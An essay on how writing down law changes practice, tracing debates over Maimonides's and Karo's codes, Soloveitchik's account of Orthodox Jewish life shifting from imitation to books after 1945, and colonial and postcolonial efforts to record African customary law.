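Moses Maimonides, a judge and physician in Egypt, completed the *Mishneh Torah* around 1180. It covers the whole of Jewish law in fourteen books, including the laws of the Temple, which had been destroyed eleven centuries earlier. Maimonides wrote in clear Hebrew, arranged the law by subject and usually gave one ruling on each point, without saying where it came from or who had disagreed.

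He explains in his introduction that persecution and hardship had reduced the number of scholars, and that few people could still understand the explanations of earlier authorities, let alone the Talmud itself. So he wanted to give everyone the whole Oral Torah without objections and rival opinions, so that a person could read the Bible and then this work, and need no other book in between. He believed Rabbi Judah the Patriarch had written the Mishnah for a similar reason, because students were becoming fewer and Jews were scattering.

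The same introduction contains an argument that weakens his case. In a passage quoted in Sefaria's *Starting in the middle*, he says that after the Talmud was completed, no court had authority over all Jews. One region could not impose its customs on another, and a later court did not have to follow an earlier authority's ruling that it found contrary to the Talmud. Maimonides himself wrote after the Talmud, so by this argument a court in Provence could reject his rulings on the same grounds. To judge a ruling, the court needed to know how he had read the Talmud, and he had left that out.

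Rabbi Abraham ben David of Posquières, in Provence, usually known as Ra'avad, saw the problem at once and wrote critical, sometimes very rude, notes on the code. *Hasagot HaRa'avad on Mishneh Torah, Foreign Worship and Customs of the Nations* comments on thirty paragraphs spread over all twelve chapters of the laws about idolatry. His main objection, in a note on the introduction, was that Maimonides left out the proofs and sources that earlier authors had given. A judge inclined to permit something might change his mind on learning from those earlier works that a greater scholar had forbidden it. When Maimonides's ruling differed from his own, the judge couldn't tell whether it rested on a great authority, a weak one or only Maimonides's preference. Ra'avad saw no reason to give up his own tradition and proofs for a book that offered none.

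Maimonides wrote in his code that anyone who believes God has a body is a heretic. Ra'avad replied in a note that greater and better men than Maimonides had held this belief because of what they had read in Scripture and in rabbinic legends, though he didn't defend the belief himself. A person who had only the code would not have guessed that respectable Jews had ever disagreed about this.

Maimonides heard similar complaints from Pinhas ben Meshullam, a judge in Alexandria. He replied in a letter that he had never told people to stop studying the Talmud, and that he taught it himself to those who wanted it. He had listed the chain of teachers in his introduction, and he had left individual names out of the laws partly so that opponents couldn't claim that Judaism rested on the opinions of a few men. But he admitted that the lack of sources was a fault. A judge had once asked him where a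 ruling in the laws of murder came from. Maimonides looked in the obvious places, couldn't find it, and remembered the passage only after his visitor had gone. He said he hoped to write a separate book of sources for such cases, but he seems never to have done so.

### Karo's table and Isserles's tablecloth

Joseph Karo, a Spanish-born rabbi who settled in Safed in Galilee, tried to avoid this fault. He spent about twenty years on the *Beit Yosef*, a long commentary that traced each law from the Talmud through the medieval authorities. He complained that there were now innumerable Torahs because so many books had appeared. He thought it presumptuous to choose between the great scholars by his own arguments, so he usually followed the majority view among Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Yehiel.

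Karo then extracted the rulings into a short code, the *Shulchan Aruch* or "set table", which appeared in print in 1565. He divided it into thirty parts so that a scholar could review the whole law every month, and he hoped that young students would learn it too. Unlike Maimonides, Karo had given his sources and recorded the disagreements, but they were in a separate and much longer book, the *Beit Yosef*.

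Moses Isserles of Kraków objected to Karo's choice of authorities. Alfasi and Maimonides belonged to the tradition of Spain and North Africa, so they could outvote Asher, who had trained in Germany. Ashkenazi Jews, whose communities lay in Germany and eastern Europe, followed later authorities of their own and many customs that Karo had left out. Isserles had been writing his own commentary when Karo's similar one, the *Beit Yosef*, appeared. He turned his material into notes on the *Shulchan Aruch* and called them the *Mappah*, or "tablecloth". Within a few years printers were setting the notes into Karo's paragraphs in a different typeface.

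Solomon Luria of Lublin rejected Karo's method itself. He complained that Karo had decided between authorities as if he had a tradition that the majority of those three was always right, and that students followed whatever they found in print. Luria thought that no scholar since the Talmud had that kind of authority, and that a ruling was only as good as its proof from the Talmud. He began his own work, which set out every opinion on a question before deciding it, but it was so thorough that he finished only a few tractates.

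Judah Loew, the Maharal of Prague, was more concerned about the person who gives the ruling. He held that a judge should work from the Talmud even though he might make mistakes. He wrote that God loves a judge who errs after using his own understanding more than one who takes a ruling from a code without knowing the reason for it and walks like a blind man on a road. He recalled the old saying about reciters who destroy the world, and thought the codifiers would never have written their codes if they had known how people would use them. Oakeshott made a related complaint about rules that summarize a practice for people who have never taken part in it, but the Maharal went further and was prepared to accept more wrong rulings for the sake of judges who understood what they were doing.

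### Rice at Passover

A ruling about rice at Passover shows what happened to an opinion as it passed through these books. The Bible forbids Jews to eat leavened grain during the festival. In the Talmud, most rabbis hold that only five kinds of grain can become leaven, and that wet rice decays instead. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri disagrees and counts rice as a grain. Near the end of the same tractate, Rav Huna recommends beets and rice as the two cooked dishes for the Passover meal, and Rav Ashi infers that nobody worries about Yohanan ben Nuri's opinion. A reader learns the ruling, the reason for it, who dissented and how a later rabbi concluded that the dissent had been rejected.

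Maimonides permits rice and beans on Passover and keeps the reason, that they decay rather than leaven. He adds that even rice dough that has swollen under a cloth is allowed. He does not mention Yohanan ben Nuri's opposing view.

By Karo's time, Ashkenazi Jews had stopped eating rice and beans at Passover. Karo mentions the practice in the *Beit Yosef* and remarks that only the Ashkenazim worry about such things. In his shorter code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, he says only that these foods do not become leaven and that people may cook with them. A Jew in Kraków who relied on the shorter code would have concluded that his parents had observed a prohibition that didn't exist.

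Isserles tells that reader in his note that some authorities forbid these foods, and that the Ashkenazi custom is to be strict and nobody should change it. But a few beans that fall into a pot don't spoil the meal, he adds, and a family may keep beans in the house. He doesn't give a reason for the custom, but later commentators did. Around 1900, Israel Meir Kagan gathered their explanations in his widely used commentary, the *Mishnah Berurah*: wheat can get mixed up with rice in storage, and people who see others baking with rice flour may think that wheat flour is allowed too.

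The Ashkenazim acquired their custom for reasons other than Yohanan ben Nuri's, and Isserles protected it. They weren't reviving his rejected opinion, which the Talmud had kept for later judges. Both explanations of the custom are still useful, because a judge who knows that the ban is a precaution can relax it in a famine, as some later authorities did. But the explanations don't settle every new case. Most Ashkenazi Jews eat potatoes at Passover, even though people can bake with potato flour as easily as with rice flour.

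### Which warnings came true

Ra'avad was right that scholars couldn't do without Maimonides's sources. In the fourteenth century, Vidal of Tolosa wrote a commentary that supplied many of them, and Karo later wrote another. Printers put both around the text, along with Ra'avad's objections, so a student who opens the *Mishneh Torah* today usually finds on the same page the disagreements that Maimonides had removed. Restoring them took about four hundred years and depended on the Talmud's survival, because nobody could have reconstructed the arguments from the code.

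Scholars mostly kept studying the Talmud, despite the fear that codes would replace it. Because Maimonides didn't cite his sources, they had to explain how he could have reached rulings that seemed to contradict the Talmud, and in many academies this became one of the main ways of studying both his code and the Talmud. The fear was closer to the truth for people who weren't scholars, many of whom learned the law from digests, some much shorter than Karo's.

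Isserles's complaint proved right in practice, since Ashkenazi communities accepted the *Shulchan Aruch* with his notes and probably would not have without them. But his notes did what he had objected to in Karo's code, setting down one version of customs that differed from town to town. Hayyim ben Bezalel, the Maharal's brother, attacked another of Isserles's law books for preferring Polish customs to German ones and encouraging people to rely on books instead of their local rabbi.

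The Maharal's warning is harder to judge, because there is no record of how well rabbis understood their own rulings before and after 1565. Some who lived soon afterwards thought he had been right. Joshua Falk, a student of both Isserles and Luria, complained that people were ruling from the *Shulchan Aruch* without studying its sources, and wrote commentaries to supply them. Samuel Eidels, another Polish rabbi of that generation, said the saying about reciters who destroy the world described the same people. In the nineteenth century, Abraham Eisenstadt replied that this had been true only before the code had commentaries. He thought a rabbi could safely rule from it now that the commentaries gave the reasons. That is a fair answer if the rabbi reads them.

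## Orthodox Jewish practice after 1945, from imitation to books

The rabbis who quarrelled over codes could assume that ordinary Jews learned most of their daily observance at home. In *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994), Haym Soloveitchik, a historian of medieval Jewish law who grew up in Boston, argues that this stopped being true of Orthodox Jews within his own lifetime. He wrote about communities of European origin in America, England and Israel, but left out the Hasidim, whose groups each follow a charismatic rabbi. He looked mainly at the *haredim*, often called ultra-Orthodox, because they changed fastest. The Modern Orthodox, who value secular education more, followed within about fifteen years.

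Jewish law covers food, dress, work and sex as well as prayer, so it amounts to a way of life. Soloveitchik thinks people absorb it by copying their parents, friends and neighbours, which he calls a mimetic tradition. His first example is the kosher kitchen, which keeps milk and meat apart. Orthodox families have separate sinks, dish towels and cupboards for the two, though he says the written law requires little of this. Mothers had extended the rules over generations and taught them to their daughters at the stove. If someone had told a housewife that her kitchen contradicted the *Shulchan Aruch*, a code of Jewish law, she would have answered "Nonsense!", because agreeing would have meant that her mother and grandmother had fed their families forbidden food for decades.

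Sometimes the tradition permitted what the law seemed to forbid. Jewish law forbids sorting on the Sabbath, such as picking chaff from wheat, yet anyone who eats fish has to separate the flesh from the bones. Jews had eaten fish on the Sabbath for some two thousand years. Israel Meir Kagan defended the practice in the *Mishnah Berurah* with reasons so weak that Soloveitchik thinks Kagan must have known they were weak. Kagan apparently assumed that so many observant people could not have been breaking the Sabbath for so long. Ashkenazi scholars had reasoned this way for centuries, and often reinterpreted texts to fit what people did.

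### How much matzah to eat

At the Passover meal, each person must eat a piece of matzah (unleavened bread) at least the size of an olive. People knew how much that was from watching their parents eat it every year. In the eighteenth century, Elijah of Vilna and Ezekiel Landau of Prague, two of the most famous Talmudists of modern times, noticed that the amounts people used for solid food didn't fit the liquid volumes found elsewhere in Jewish law, which implied that the solid amounts should be about twice as large. Scholars found the problem interesting, but even the most meticulous went on eating the old amount.

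Around 1940, Yeshayahu Karelitz, a rabbi known as the Hazon Ish, again argued that scholars had underestimated the size of olives in Talmudic times, and insisted on a piece roughly twice the usual size. This time, some people began to follow him within a decade, and by the 1990s younger Orthodox Jews treated the larger amount as almost obligatory.

Soloveitchik attributes the change to how people reacted when a book contradicted what they remembered. Their grandparents had assumed that somebody must have misread the book, but they assumed that their grandparents had been wrong. Neither the strength of the argument nor the prestige of its supporters can explain the change, since the argument had been available for nearly two centuries and had the support of Elijah and Landau, who were both prestigious.

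Here, people who corrected their practice by the text moved away from what their parents had done, although a written standard can also keep a practice from drifting. Whether they moved back towards the practice of Talmudic times depends on how big an olive was then, which the scholars disagreed about.

Rivka Press Schwartz, a school administrator who trained as a historian of science, proposes a different explanation for a similar story, in which Kagan's grandson refused to use Kagan's own cup for the Sabbath blessing over wine in case it held too little. In *Of Metrology and Mimesis* (2019), Schwartz suggests that the story reflects the adoption of standard units. When every town had its own measures, a person knew only the local amount. Once everyone used the metric system or something like it, people could compare the amounts that different authorities required and choose the largest.

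This helps explain how a stricter amount could spread from one country to another. It explains the matzah less well, because Landau and Elijah had found the mismatch long before and hardly anyone had acted on it. Standard units also make it just as easy to choose the smaller amount. Schwartz says people chose the larger one out of caution, awe of God or both, but she still needs to explain why they were so cautious.

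### What migration did to habit

Soloveitchik traces the loss of confidence to migration. In Eastern Europe, Jews had lived for centuries beside peoples with their own languages, religions and dress, and joining them was almost unthinkable. A Jew put on his fringed undergarment in the morning with as little thought as other men gave to putting on socks. In America he could see that people lived differently, so wearing it became a choice that needed a reason. The Holocaust then destroyed the communities that might have kept the old ways going. It also left few people who could contradict what the emigrants' children believed about how their grandparents had lived.

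The immigrants mostly kept their habits. The change began in the mid-1950s among their children and grandchildren, and the new style was dominant, or nearly so, by the mid-1970s. By then many families lived much like other middle-class Americans. Women wore fashionable wigs, couples ate out at kosher French and Chinese restaurants, and bands at very religious weddings played rock music with acceptable lyrics. Soloveitchik thinks religious observance now had to mark Jews as different almost by itself. People also distrusted habits they might have picked up from their surroundings, and the sacred texts seemed to be the one thing those surroundings hadn't influenced.

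### Why reading made people stricter

A habit only has to be roughly right. Few families could have said how many grams of matzah they ate, just as few men know how many inches wide their tie is. Someone who has started to ask wants an exact answer and has to look for it in a book. Writing is also a poor way to teach a physical action such as tying shoelaces. Different authors describe the same simple act differently, so the reader ends up with several opinions about something his father did without thinking.

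For a reader who believes that God's will is at stake, the safest course is to satisfy as many of the opinions in the books as he can. Suppose opinions on some minimum amount are spread evenly between 20 and 50 grams. A person who consults one book at random will find, on average, a minimum of 35 grams. Someone who consults five and wants to satisfy them all will need 45 grams on average, even though no author has become stricter. The number of books doesn't affect a family that eats what it has always eaten.

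Custom could not reliably hold this back once people took the text as the authority. According to Soloveitchik, a custom may add a restriction to the written law, but people must almost always drop one that permits what the law forbids. They therefore lose mostly their lenient customs. Custom had protected lenient practices mainly because people couldn't imagine doing things differently, and migration changed that.

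According to a story from the 1970s that Eleff recounts in *Response*, a teacher at a girls' school warned her students not to eat in a home with only one kitchen sink. By then, handbooks of Jewish law commonly recommended two. One student replied that she could no longer eat at the home of her grandfather, Moshe Feinstein, one of the leading authorities on Jewish law in America. Eleff has the story only at second hand, but it fits Soloveitchik's argument. Housewives had added a precaution to the law, handbooks had adopted it, and the teacher treated it as a requirement that ruled out even Feinstein's home.

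Texts don't always lead to strictness. In a review for The Jewish Press, Aryeh Klapper reports that Soloveitchik allows for a text-based society that is more lenient than the mimetic one before it. With the same five books, a reader looking for permission could get by with an average of 25 grams. In *Response*, Jeffrey Woolf warns that people who no longer hear God's word in the texts may judge them by the values of the day and drop whatever doesn't fit. More books give readers a wider range of answers, and whether they choose a strict or a lenient one depends on what they want from the books.

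### Scholars as the remaining models

At the end of the Second World War, the United States had thirty Jewish day schools with about 5,800 pupils. By the 1990s it had 570 schools with well over 160,000 pupils. Many young men also spent years in a *yeshivah*, an academy for the study of Talmud. In Europe, these academies had mostly trained a small elite. Soloveitchik describes the new ones as apprenticeships in the Jewish way of life, because families and neighbourhoods no longer provided that training.

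People therefore still learn by imitation, a point that Klapper says readers of the essay often missed. In the book edition, Soloveitchik compares a mimetic society to America, where an immigrant can learn to be an American from the plumber and the policeman as well as from teachers and friends. In a society based on texts, only someone who has mastered the texts is fully accepted as a model, and what people copy from anyone else is provisional until a text confirms it.

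Parents, synagogue elders and the leaders of local study groups had once shared religious authority, but much of it passed to the heads of the academies, who began to decide political questions that Jewish law hardly covers. In 1990, a ninety-five-year-old sage's view determined whether one Israeli party could form a government, and his speech was broadcast on national television. With so few authorities to compare, people may find it hard to tell a scholar's personal caution from the tradition. Surgical residents, by contrast, could compare several attendings and notice which demands were only one surgeon's preference.

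### The fear that was missing at Yom Kippur

Soloveitchik thinks Orthodox Jews also lost a fear of God's judgment that no handbook could have recorded. In 1959 he spent the High Holidays at a famous yeshivah in Bnei Brak, near Tel Aviv. The prayer was longer and more intense than any he had known, but he felt that the students weren't afraid. In the Boston synagogue of his childhood, most of the older congregants had come from small towns in Eastern Europe and no longer kept the Sabbath or ate kosher food. They were bored for most of the service, but they fell silent and wept at the end of Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, when God was supposed to decide who would live and who would die.

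Soloveitchik attributes the difference to what people learn as children about why things happen. A modern child hears that germs cause illness and takes germs for granted without ever seeing one. In the old towns, children learned in the same way that God caused illness and recovery. Soloveitchik thinks religious Jews still believe God directs their lives, but they believe it as a principle, on top of a scientific explanation, and no longer experience it as a plain fact. He suggests that many sought "solace in the pressure of His yoke" because they had lost the sense of His presence.

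Many readers thought the turn to books caused this loss. According to Klapper, Soloveitchik rejects that reading in the book edition and argues that the migration and what followed it caused both the loss and the turn to books. A society that lives by texts could still believe in an intimate God, just as one that learns by imitation could believe in a mechanical universe.

In *Responding to "Rupture and Reconstruction"* (1997), Hillel Goldberg, a rabbi and newspaper editor, objects that nobody can read other people's souls by watching them pray. He says that he and others had asked people in Israel, and that countless individuals told them they perceived God as a daily, natural force, though they didn't say so loudly because they lived in cynical times. Goldberg expects Soloveitchik to answer that such people are reporting a conviction and not an experience, and he points out that no statement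 could then count against Soloveitchik's thesis.

The objection is a good one, although Goldberg's evidence has a similar weakness, because people who hold the belief only as a principle might describe it in the same words. Another problem with Soloveitchik's comparison is that he compared elderly immigrants with young students, and old people have more reason to tremble at a prayer about who will die. He says he has since looked for the same fear in many congregations and hardly found it among the native-born, but this too is an impression.

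Schwartz grew up among haredim and first read Soloveitchik's essay at eighteen. She thought he had misjudged haredi strictness, because the strictness she saw around her came from devotion. Decades later, after reading memoirs of Eastern Europe, she came to think he had seen something real in the old men of his father's synagogue. She still rejects the idea that strict observance makes up for a lack of feeling.

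### When the break came

Goldberg also thinks Soloveitchik confused cause and effect. Most Jews, including many Orthodox ones, had lost their living link to the tradition long before, some as much as five generations earlier, and the new books helped them restore it. But Soloveitchik also says people turned to books because imitation had failed, so the two views are closer than Goldberg allows. Goldberg adds that computers had made books cheap to produce and that every field was becoming more specialized. These changes may help explain the surge in handbooks in the 1980s, but they don't explain why people started eating more matzah in the 1950s.

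He also sees an old pattern in which Jews came to rely more on texts and less on imitation, as when scholars compiled the Mishnah, the Talmud and the *Shulchan Aruch*. Aspaqlaria's blog post *Rupture and Reconstruction at 25 Years* (2019) notes that Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Aruch*, was a refugee from the expulsion of the Jews from Spain. If the pattern holds, Soloveitchik described a common response to broken communities, which makes his case less unusual but his mechanism more important.

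The historian Glenn Dynner placed the break in Eastern Europe, where the First World War had scattered whole communities. He also cited work by Michael Broyde and Shlomo Pill, who argue that textual and mimetic methods had existed side by side since the Middle Ages. In his reply, Soloveitchik (2022) says he has spent some forty-five years documenting that coexistence. When the Talmud conflicted with what their communities did, medieval scholars in Germany and northern France reinterpreted the text. Scholars elsewhere in Europe usually followed the text themselves and tried, with varying energy, to change ordinary people's habits. But now, Soloveitchik says, Ashkenazi Jews have only the texts left, for the first time in more than a thousand years.

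That answers the point about coexistence, but Soloveitchik's answer about dates is weaker. He says that Eastern Europe never went through a "rupture", by which he means migration and the acculturation that followed. Yet in 1994 he wrote that the old balance began to break down there in the last decades of the nineteenth century. He based this on a contrast between two works on Jewish law. Yehiel Michel Epstein, in the *Arukh ha-Shulhan*, tended to treat common practice as valid in itself, while Kagan, in the *Mishnah Berurah*, tested it against the written sources. Dynner replied that the two men had almost the same aims and published at about the same time. Soloveitchik concedes some errors in his dates but stands by the rulings he compared, and he admits exceptions on both sides, such as the fish.

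One of Kagan's own rulings complicates the later version of the argument. Around the end of the First World War, he ruled in Eastern Europe that girls needed to study religious texts because the home could no longer pass the tradition on to them. This was a generation before the change that Soloveitchik dates to the 1950s. Soloveitchik now says that some traits of the new culture appeared there between the wars, but that hundreds of thousands of Jews would have continued in the old ways if they had lived.

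Soloveitchik once attributed women's entry into Talmud study to the same break, but he has withdrawn that part of his thesis. In the 2020 edition he credits mainly feminism and household appliances, which gave women time to study, and he thinks the change would have happened in Eastern Europe too. Soloveitchik acknowledged in 1994 that he had left out women's education, but Schwartz makes the broader criticism that a theory of Orthodoxy can't neglect half of its members, especially when they had little access to authority over the texts.

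Eleff reports that Isaac Chavel and Mark Steiner instead blamed an increasingly right-wing rabbinic culture, including the Hungarian customs of the Satmar Hasidim, who brought stricter standards for slaughtering animals and separating men from women. Soloveitchik answered that such an insular group could hardly have reached young people across the Orthodox world. Eleff finds merit in Chavel and Steiner's criticism, because charismatic leaders were also drawing American Protestants towards fundamentalism in the same decades.

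### Impressions, and what could test them

Soloveitchik read haredi books, listened to lectures on cassette and spent time in haredi neighbourhoods. He claimed no new facts, and wrote that the value of his interpretation depended on how well it matched his readers' experience. Many readers recognized their experience in it. But Eleff suggests that Modern Orthodox readers also took comfort in a theory that cast their stricter neighbours as the innovators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

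Schwartz says the discussion badly needs data from social science. Some of the claims would be fairly easy to check. A researcher could record how much matzah Passover guides recommended in each decade and ask several generations of the same families how much they ate. If Soloveitchik is right, people should have changed most where books contradicted a family habit, and sooner in families whose older relatives had died or lived far away. If Chavel and Steiner are right, strictness should have spread through particular rabbis and their students, even to families whose grandparents were alive and nearby.

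Soloveitchik discusses Hungary as a comparison in a note. Orthodox Jews there encountered the modern world without migrating and became stricter early, which he attributes mainly to their struggle with Reform Judaism. They submitted completely to the text of the *Shulchan Aruch* but kept their inherited practices. Competition with a rival group can apparently make people stricter while they still have habits to copy. Jews from Muslim countries, whom he left out because they met modernity much later, would make another useful comparison. If their practice became stricter only after the generation that had grown up in the old communities lost its influence, that would support his account with a case he didn't use to build it.

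## African customary law and its written versions

Jewish codifiers wrote down the practice of their own communities. In colonial Africa, many of those who tried to record local custom were foreigners, either officials who governed by it or scholars who wanted courts to apply it. Their disagreements repeated much of an 1814 argument between two German jurists.

In 1814, Germans lived under a mixture of Roman law, local custom and the statutes of many separate states. Anton Thibaut, a law professor in Heidelberg, called that year for one clear civil code for the whole country. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a professor in Berlin, replied within the year in *On the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence*. He argued that a people's law grows out of its shared convictions and customs, much as its language does. In his view, jurists can refine this law, but a legislator who codifies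 it before they properly understand it will make their errors permanent. Germany's first national civil code took effect in 1900.

Savigny's argument raises the question of who can say what a people's shared practice is. He gave that task to learned jurists, and spent most of his career on Roman law, which few ordinary Germans knew. In Africa, chiefs, elders, colonial officials, professors and judges all claimed to speak for custom. Women and young people usually had less say.

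### Settling a dispute without a text

Customary law in much of Africa governs marriage, inheritance, land and the choice of leaders. *Stating the Customary* (Ubink, 2011) explains that outside the state courts customary norms are negotiable, and that people work out what the norms require as they settle each dispute. The South African legal scholar Tom Bennett compares these norms to a repertoire. In a passage that Himonga and Diallo (2017) quote in *Decolonisation and Teaching Law in Africa*, he says that oral rules may overlap and contradict one another, and that a discerning judge picks whichever suits the case best.

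*'Changing Traditions to Meet Current Altering Conditions'* (Shadle, 1999) describes a case from a colonial-era court of the Gusii people in western Kenya. Ondieki had paid bridewealth to the parents of his wife, Kemunto, who now lived with another man. Living with another man's wife was an offence under Gusii custom, and nobody disputed the facts. But Kemunto told the elders that Ondieki had beaten her, called her barren and driven her out, and that he hadn't come looking for her in seven years. The elders dismissed the case. They declared her the wife of the man she lived with and said he could pay bridewealth when he wished.

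In this and similar cases, the elders weighed a husband's claim on his wife against his duty to go after her if she left. A written rule could include that duty, but its author would have to think of it in advance, along with everything else that might matter in a marriage.

The same freedom lets a judge favour his friends. A headman in northern Namibia told Ubink that before his community wrote down its fines, leaders might charge someone they found disrespectful four cows instead of two. An outsider would struggle to tell such a fine from a wise adjustment to the circumstances, since the leader could explain both the same way.

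### A code in Natal and the fear of one in Kenya

The British colony of Natal, now part of South Africa, made a code of "native law" binding in 1891. The code covered matters such as the status of women, the authority of homestead heads and the payment of bridewealth. White legislators and officials made the final decisions about what counted as custom. Tuori (2010), in *Legal Pluralism and Modernization*, notes that they used the technical vocabulary of Western law and calls the code the most extreme case of the transformation of customary law.

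The government also set up a board to revise the code, so that the code wouldn't hold people back as they changed. S. H. Fazan, a district officer in Kenya whose memorandum Shadle quotes, found that restrictions had prevented the board from making any amendments. Later only Parliament could change the code, and it had neither the time nor the knowledge. Fazan concluded that Kenya should on no account attempt a code.

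Most British administrators in Kenya agreed with him from the 1930s until about 1960. They said that a code would "crystallize" custom at a time when land tenure and marriage were changing quickly, and they wanted to guide the changes. They may well have been right about codes, but they were also protecting their own power against the colony's judges. As long as custom remained unwritten, district officers could claim that only people who knew Africans well should supervise the African courts. When a member of Kenya's legislature asked when judges would take over these courts, the official in charge of them drafted a reply saying that judges couldn't be expected to handle uncodified law.

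From the 1940s, they did set up local panels to discuss and record custom, though the courts did not have to follow them. Members included chiefs, court elders, African clergymen, younger "progressive" men and occasionally a woman. Many had decided cases themselves, so Shadle could use the minutes of the South Nyanza panel and the records of several hundred adultery cases to compare what such men said about custom with how they applied it.

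The panel allowed an accused man two defences: that the husband had consented, or that the accused had himself paid bridewealth to the woman's parents. Neither would have cleared the man who lived with Kemunto. But Mariga, a member of the panel, helped acquit another man because the woman had already lived with him for three years. The panel also disapproved of divorce, but a British officer found that Gusii courts granted slightly over half of divorce petitions and neighbouring Luo courts granted three-quarters.

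In at least one adultery case, the court ruled before the panel wrote the minute that contradicts its ruling, so the elders weren't always defying a text. The elders seem to have described custom more strictly than they practised it. Someone who asks them for a general rule, rather than about a particular couple, will probably hear a simpler and harsher rule than they would apply.

But the elders' discretion did not generally favour women. They usually helped husbands get their wives back, even when a wife had clearly left of her own accord. The panel wrote that a union without the woman's consent was not a true marriage, but courts tended to ignore women who said they had been forced to marry. Binding minutes would have hurt Kemunto but helped these women. District officers were supposed to catch unjust decisions, but nearly all the files Shadle read bore no more than an officer's initials.

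### The restatement projects

As independence approached, British scholars tried to write custom down without making the text binding. Antony Allott and his colleagues at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London ran the Restatement of African Law Project from 1959 to 1977 and published volumes on Kenya, Malawi, Botswana and Ghana. They met panels of court judges, chiefs, elders, educated young people and, where possible, women. According to Ubink, they said that the panels examined real or hypothetical disputes instead of just answering questions about rules, and they circulated detailed drafts to others who administered the law. This was a sensible precaution against gaps like the one between minutes and judgments in South Nyanza.

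The restatements were written for judges and legislators, mostly in English, because ordinary people were thought to know their customs fairly well. Allott argued that a restatement would not freeze the law if judges treated it as a guide and listened to evidence that custom had changed. Ubink replies that judges needed the guide because they had trouble finding out what the custom was, so such evidence might not easily persuade them. Shadle says that Kenya's restatement eventually became a code in practice.

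Court rulings can have the same effect. In 2003, a Ghanaian judge told Ubink that customary law was what was in the courts, and that local practice differed from it "because of ignorance and opportunity". He felt bound to follow earlier rulings even when he knew people did something else. He was like the inspector with a fixed standard in the first section's arithmetic, but his standard was an earlier judge's account of the custom, which may have been wrong or out of date from the start.

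Ethiopia, which had never been a European colony apart from a brief Italian occupation, chose modern codes instead. The French jurist René David, who helped draft the civil code of 1960, described it as a programme for a total transformation of society. People outside the cities hardly used it. A. Arthur Schiller, a law professor at Columbia University, wanted to show Ethiopian judges that their country had a legal tradition they could build on. He collected *fethas*, written statements of customary law that communities in northern Ethiopia and Eritrea had made for themselves, some of them in the nineteenth century.

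Schiller looked for the oldest and most authentic texts, but modern speakers of Tigrinya, the language of the *fethas*, could hardly understand them. Tuori points out that local people probably still cited these texts as the source of their law, although their interpretation had long since departed from the original meaning. Schiller, who never completed the publication, was translating the words without the practice from which people learned how to apply them.

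Tuori thinks that many of the restatement projects failed mainly because the new African leaders had little interest in them. These leaders wanted development and national unity, and they associated customary law with the chiefs through whom colonial governments had ruled. In 1972, the head of a legal institute in Kampala asked the London project for help with a restatement for Uganda, but his government opposed the idea. In Ethiopia, the revolution of 1974–75 ended Schiller's project, and the new government nationalized land, which removed much of the need for a record of who could hold it.

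He also blames the scholars' shared belief that they could record custom neutrally. They relied on Western-educated lawyers to interpret it, and made the views of old tribal leaders permanent. The political explanation fits the projects that stopped, but not the volumes that the London group finished, which courts did use. If those volumes failed, it was because they preserved one version of a practice that people went on changing.

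A binding code could affect behavior even less. When Tanzania codified customary law in the 1960s, it mostly adopted one set of customs and left out the others. Ubink reports that the groups whose customs the code left out quietly kept following them.

### Communities that state their own law

In May 1993, three years after Namibia became independent, the leaders of six Owambo communities in the north held a workshop on their customary law. They wanted to harmonize their rules and bring the treatment of women into line with the new constitution. By custom, a dead man's property went to his relatives on his mother's side. They were supposed to support his widow if she was in need, but often drove her and her children out of the house. If she stayed, she had to pay the local headman for the land she already lived on.

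A woman from the President's office told the workshop that widows needed protection. The leaders decided unanimously that nobody should chase a widow from her land or make her pay for it again. Each community was then to write the agreed norms into its own laws. The leaders had their own reasons to do this, because many people distrusted them for having worked with the South African regime that ruled Namibia before independence, and the new government had vague plans to codify customary law itself.

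Ubink studied the results in one of these communities, Uukwambi, in 2009 and 2010. Its written laws consisted of eleven pages on courts, crimes, property and conduct, and thirteen further articles that mostly listed penalties. Headmen and headwomen received copies, and court officials usually read out the relevant passage when they opened a case. Villagers could now challenge a fine that didn't match the list. In one village they complained to a senior headwoman, who ordered the headman to correct it. People with little power could thus use the text to correct the person who judged them, whereas the surgeons Bosk watched mostly corrected their juniors.

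The change for widows seems to have been large. In a survey from 1992–93, 58 percent of 63 women in Uukwambi were convinced they would inherit nothing from their husbands. When Ubink later surveyed 162 people there, 81 percent knew that relatives may not take a widow's land. Of those who knew, 92 percent had not heard of this happening in their village in the previous three years. Leaders and missionaries had tried to protect Owambo widows for about a century, largely without success.

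The written laws were not the only cause of the change. A national statute banned the same practices in 2002, and such cases at the regional land boards dwindled in the years after that, not immediately after 1993. Public opinion had also turned before the leaders wrote anything down. In the earlier survey, about 96 percent of respondents in Uukwambi disagreed that the husband's family should inherit everything.

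Still, 64 percent of the people who knew the norm said it came from customary law, and only 21 percent said it came from the statute. People often added that a child who takes over the land after both parents die must pay the headman, a payment that the statute forbids but the written laws of Uukwambi do not. So they had apparently learned the norm mainly as custom. In Ghana, by contrast, a 1985 statute gave widows and children most of a dead man's estate, but a 1998 study found that widows still received little, although many people had heard of the law. The Owambo leaders probably succeeded because they put their authority behind a norm that most people already wanted.

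The written laws were less well known, with only 41 percent of respondents aware that they existed. The share was 57 percent among men, 29 percent among women and 17 percent among people in their twenties. Almost everyone who knew of the laws said that they had made court decisions fairer. But these were just 66 people, and the survey can't show what the others would have thought. About two-thirds of respondents had never attended a traditional court in their village.

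Ubink doubts that other communities can easily copy Uukwambi. Its laws fix fines, which are easy to write down, and leave out most of family law, where a court has to consider how both parties behaved. Its leaders also had little money to lose. A homestead plot with its fields cost about 80 US dollars there, while a much smaller plot near Kumasi, in Ghana, was worth about 1,500. A chief who earns a living from such land has more reason to keep the rules vague or write them in his own favour.

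### Living and official law in South Africa

Lawyers in South Africa distinguish living customary law, the norms a community now follows, from official customary law, the version in statutes, court rulings and textbooks. The 1996 constitution recognizes customary law but makes it subject to constitutional rights such as equality between the sexes. The Constitutional Court has held that this recognition covers living customary law.

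*The Consequences of the Statutory Regulation of Customary Law* (Osman, 2019) shows how far written customary law could differ from practice. In older practice, a man's heir took his place and received his property in order to look after the family. The Black Administration Act of 1927 said that a dead man's movable property should in general pass according to "Black law and custom", but did not define it. Magistrates applied a rigid rule that the nearest male relative inherits, when they could have asked what families did, and they let him ignore the duties that went with the property.

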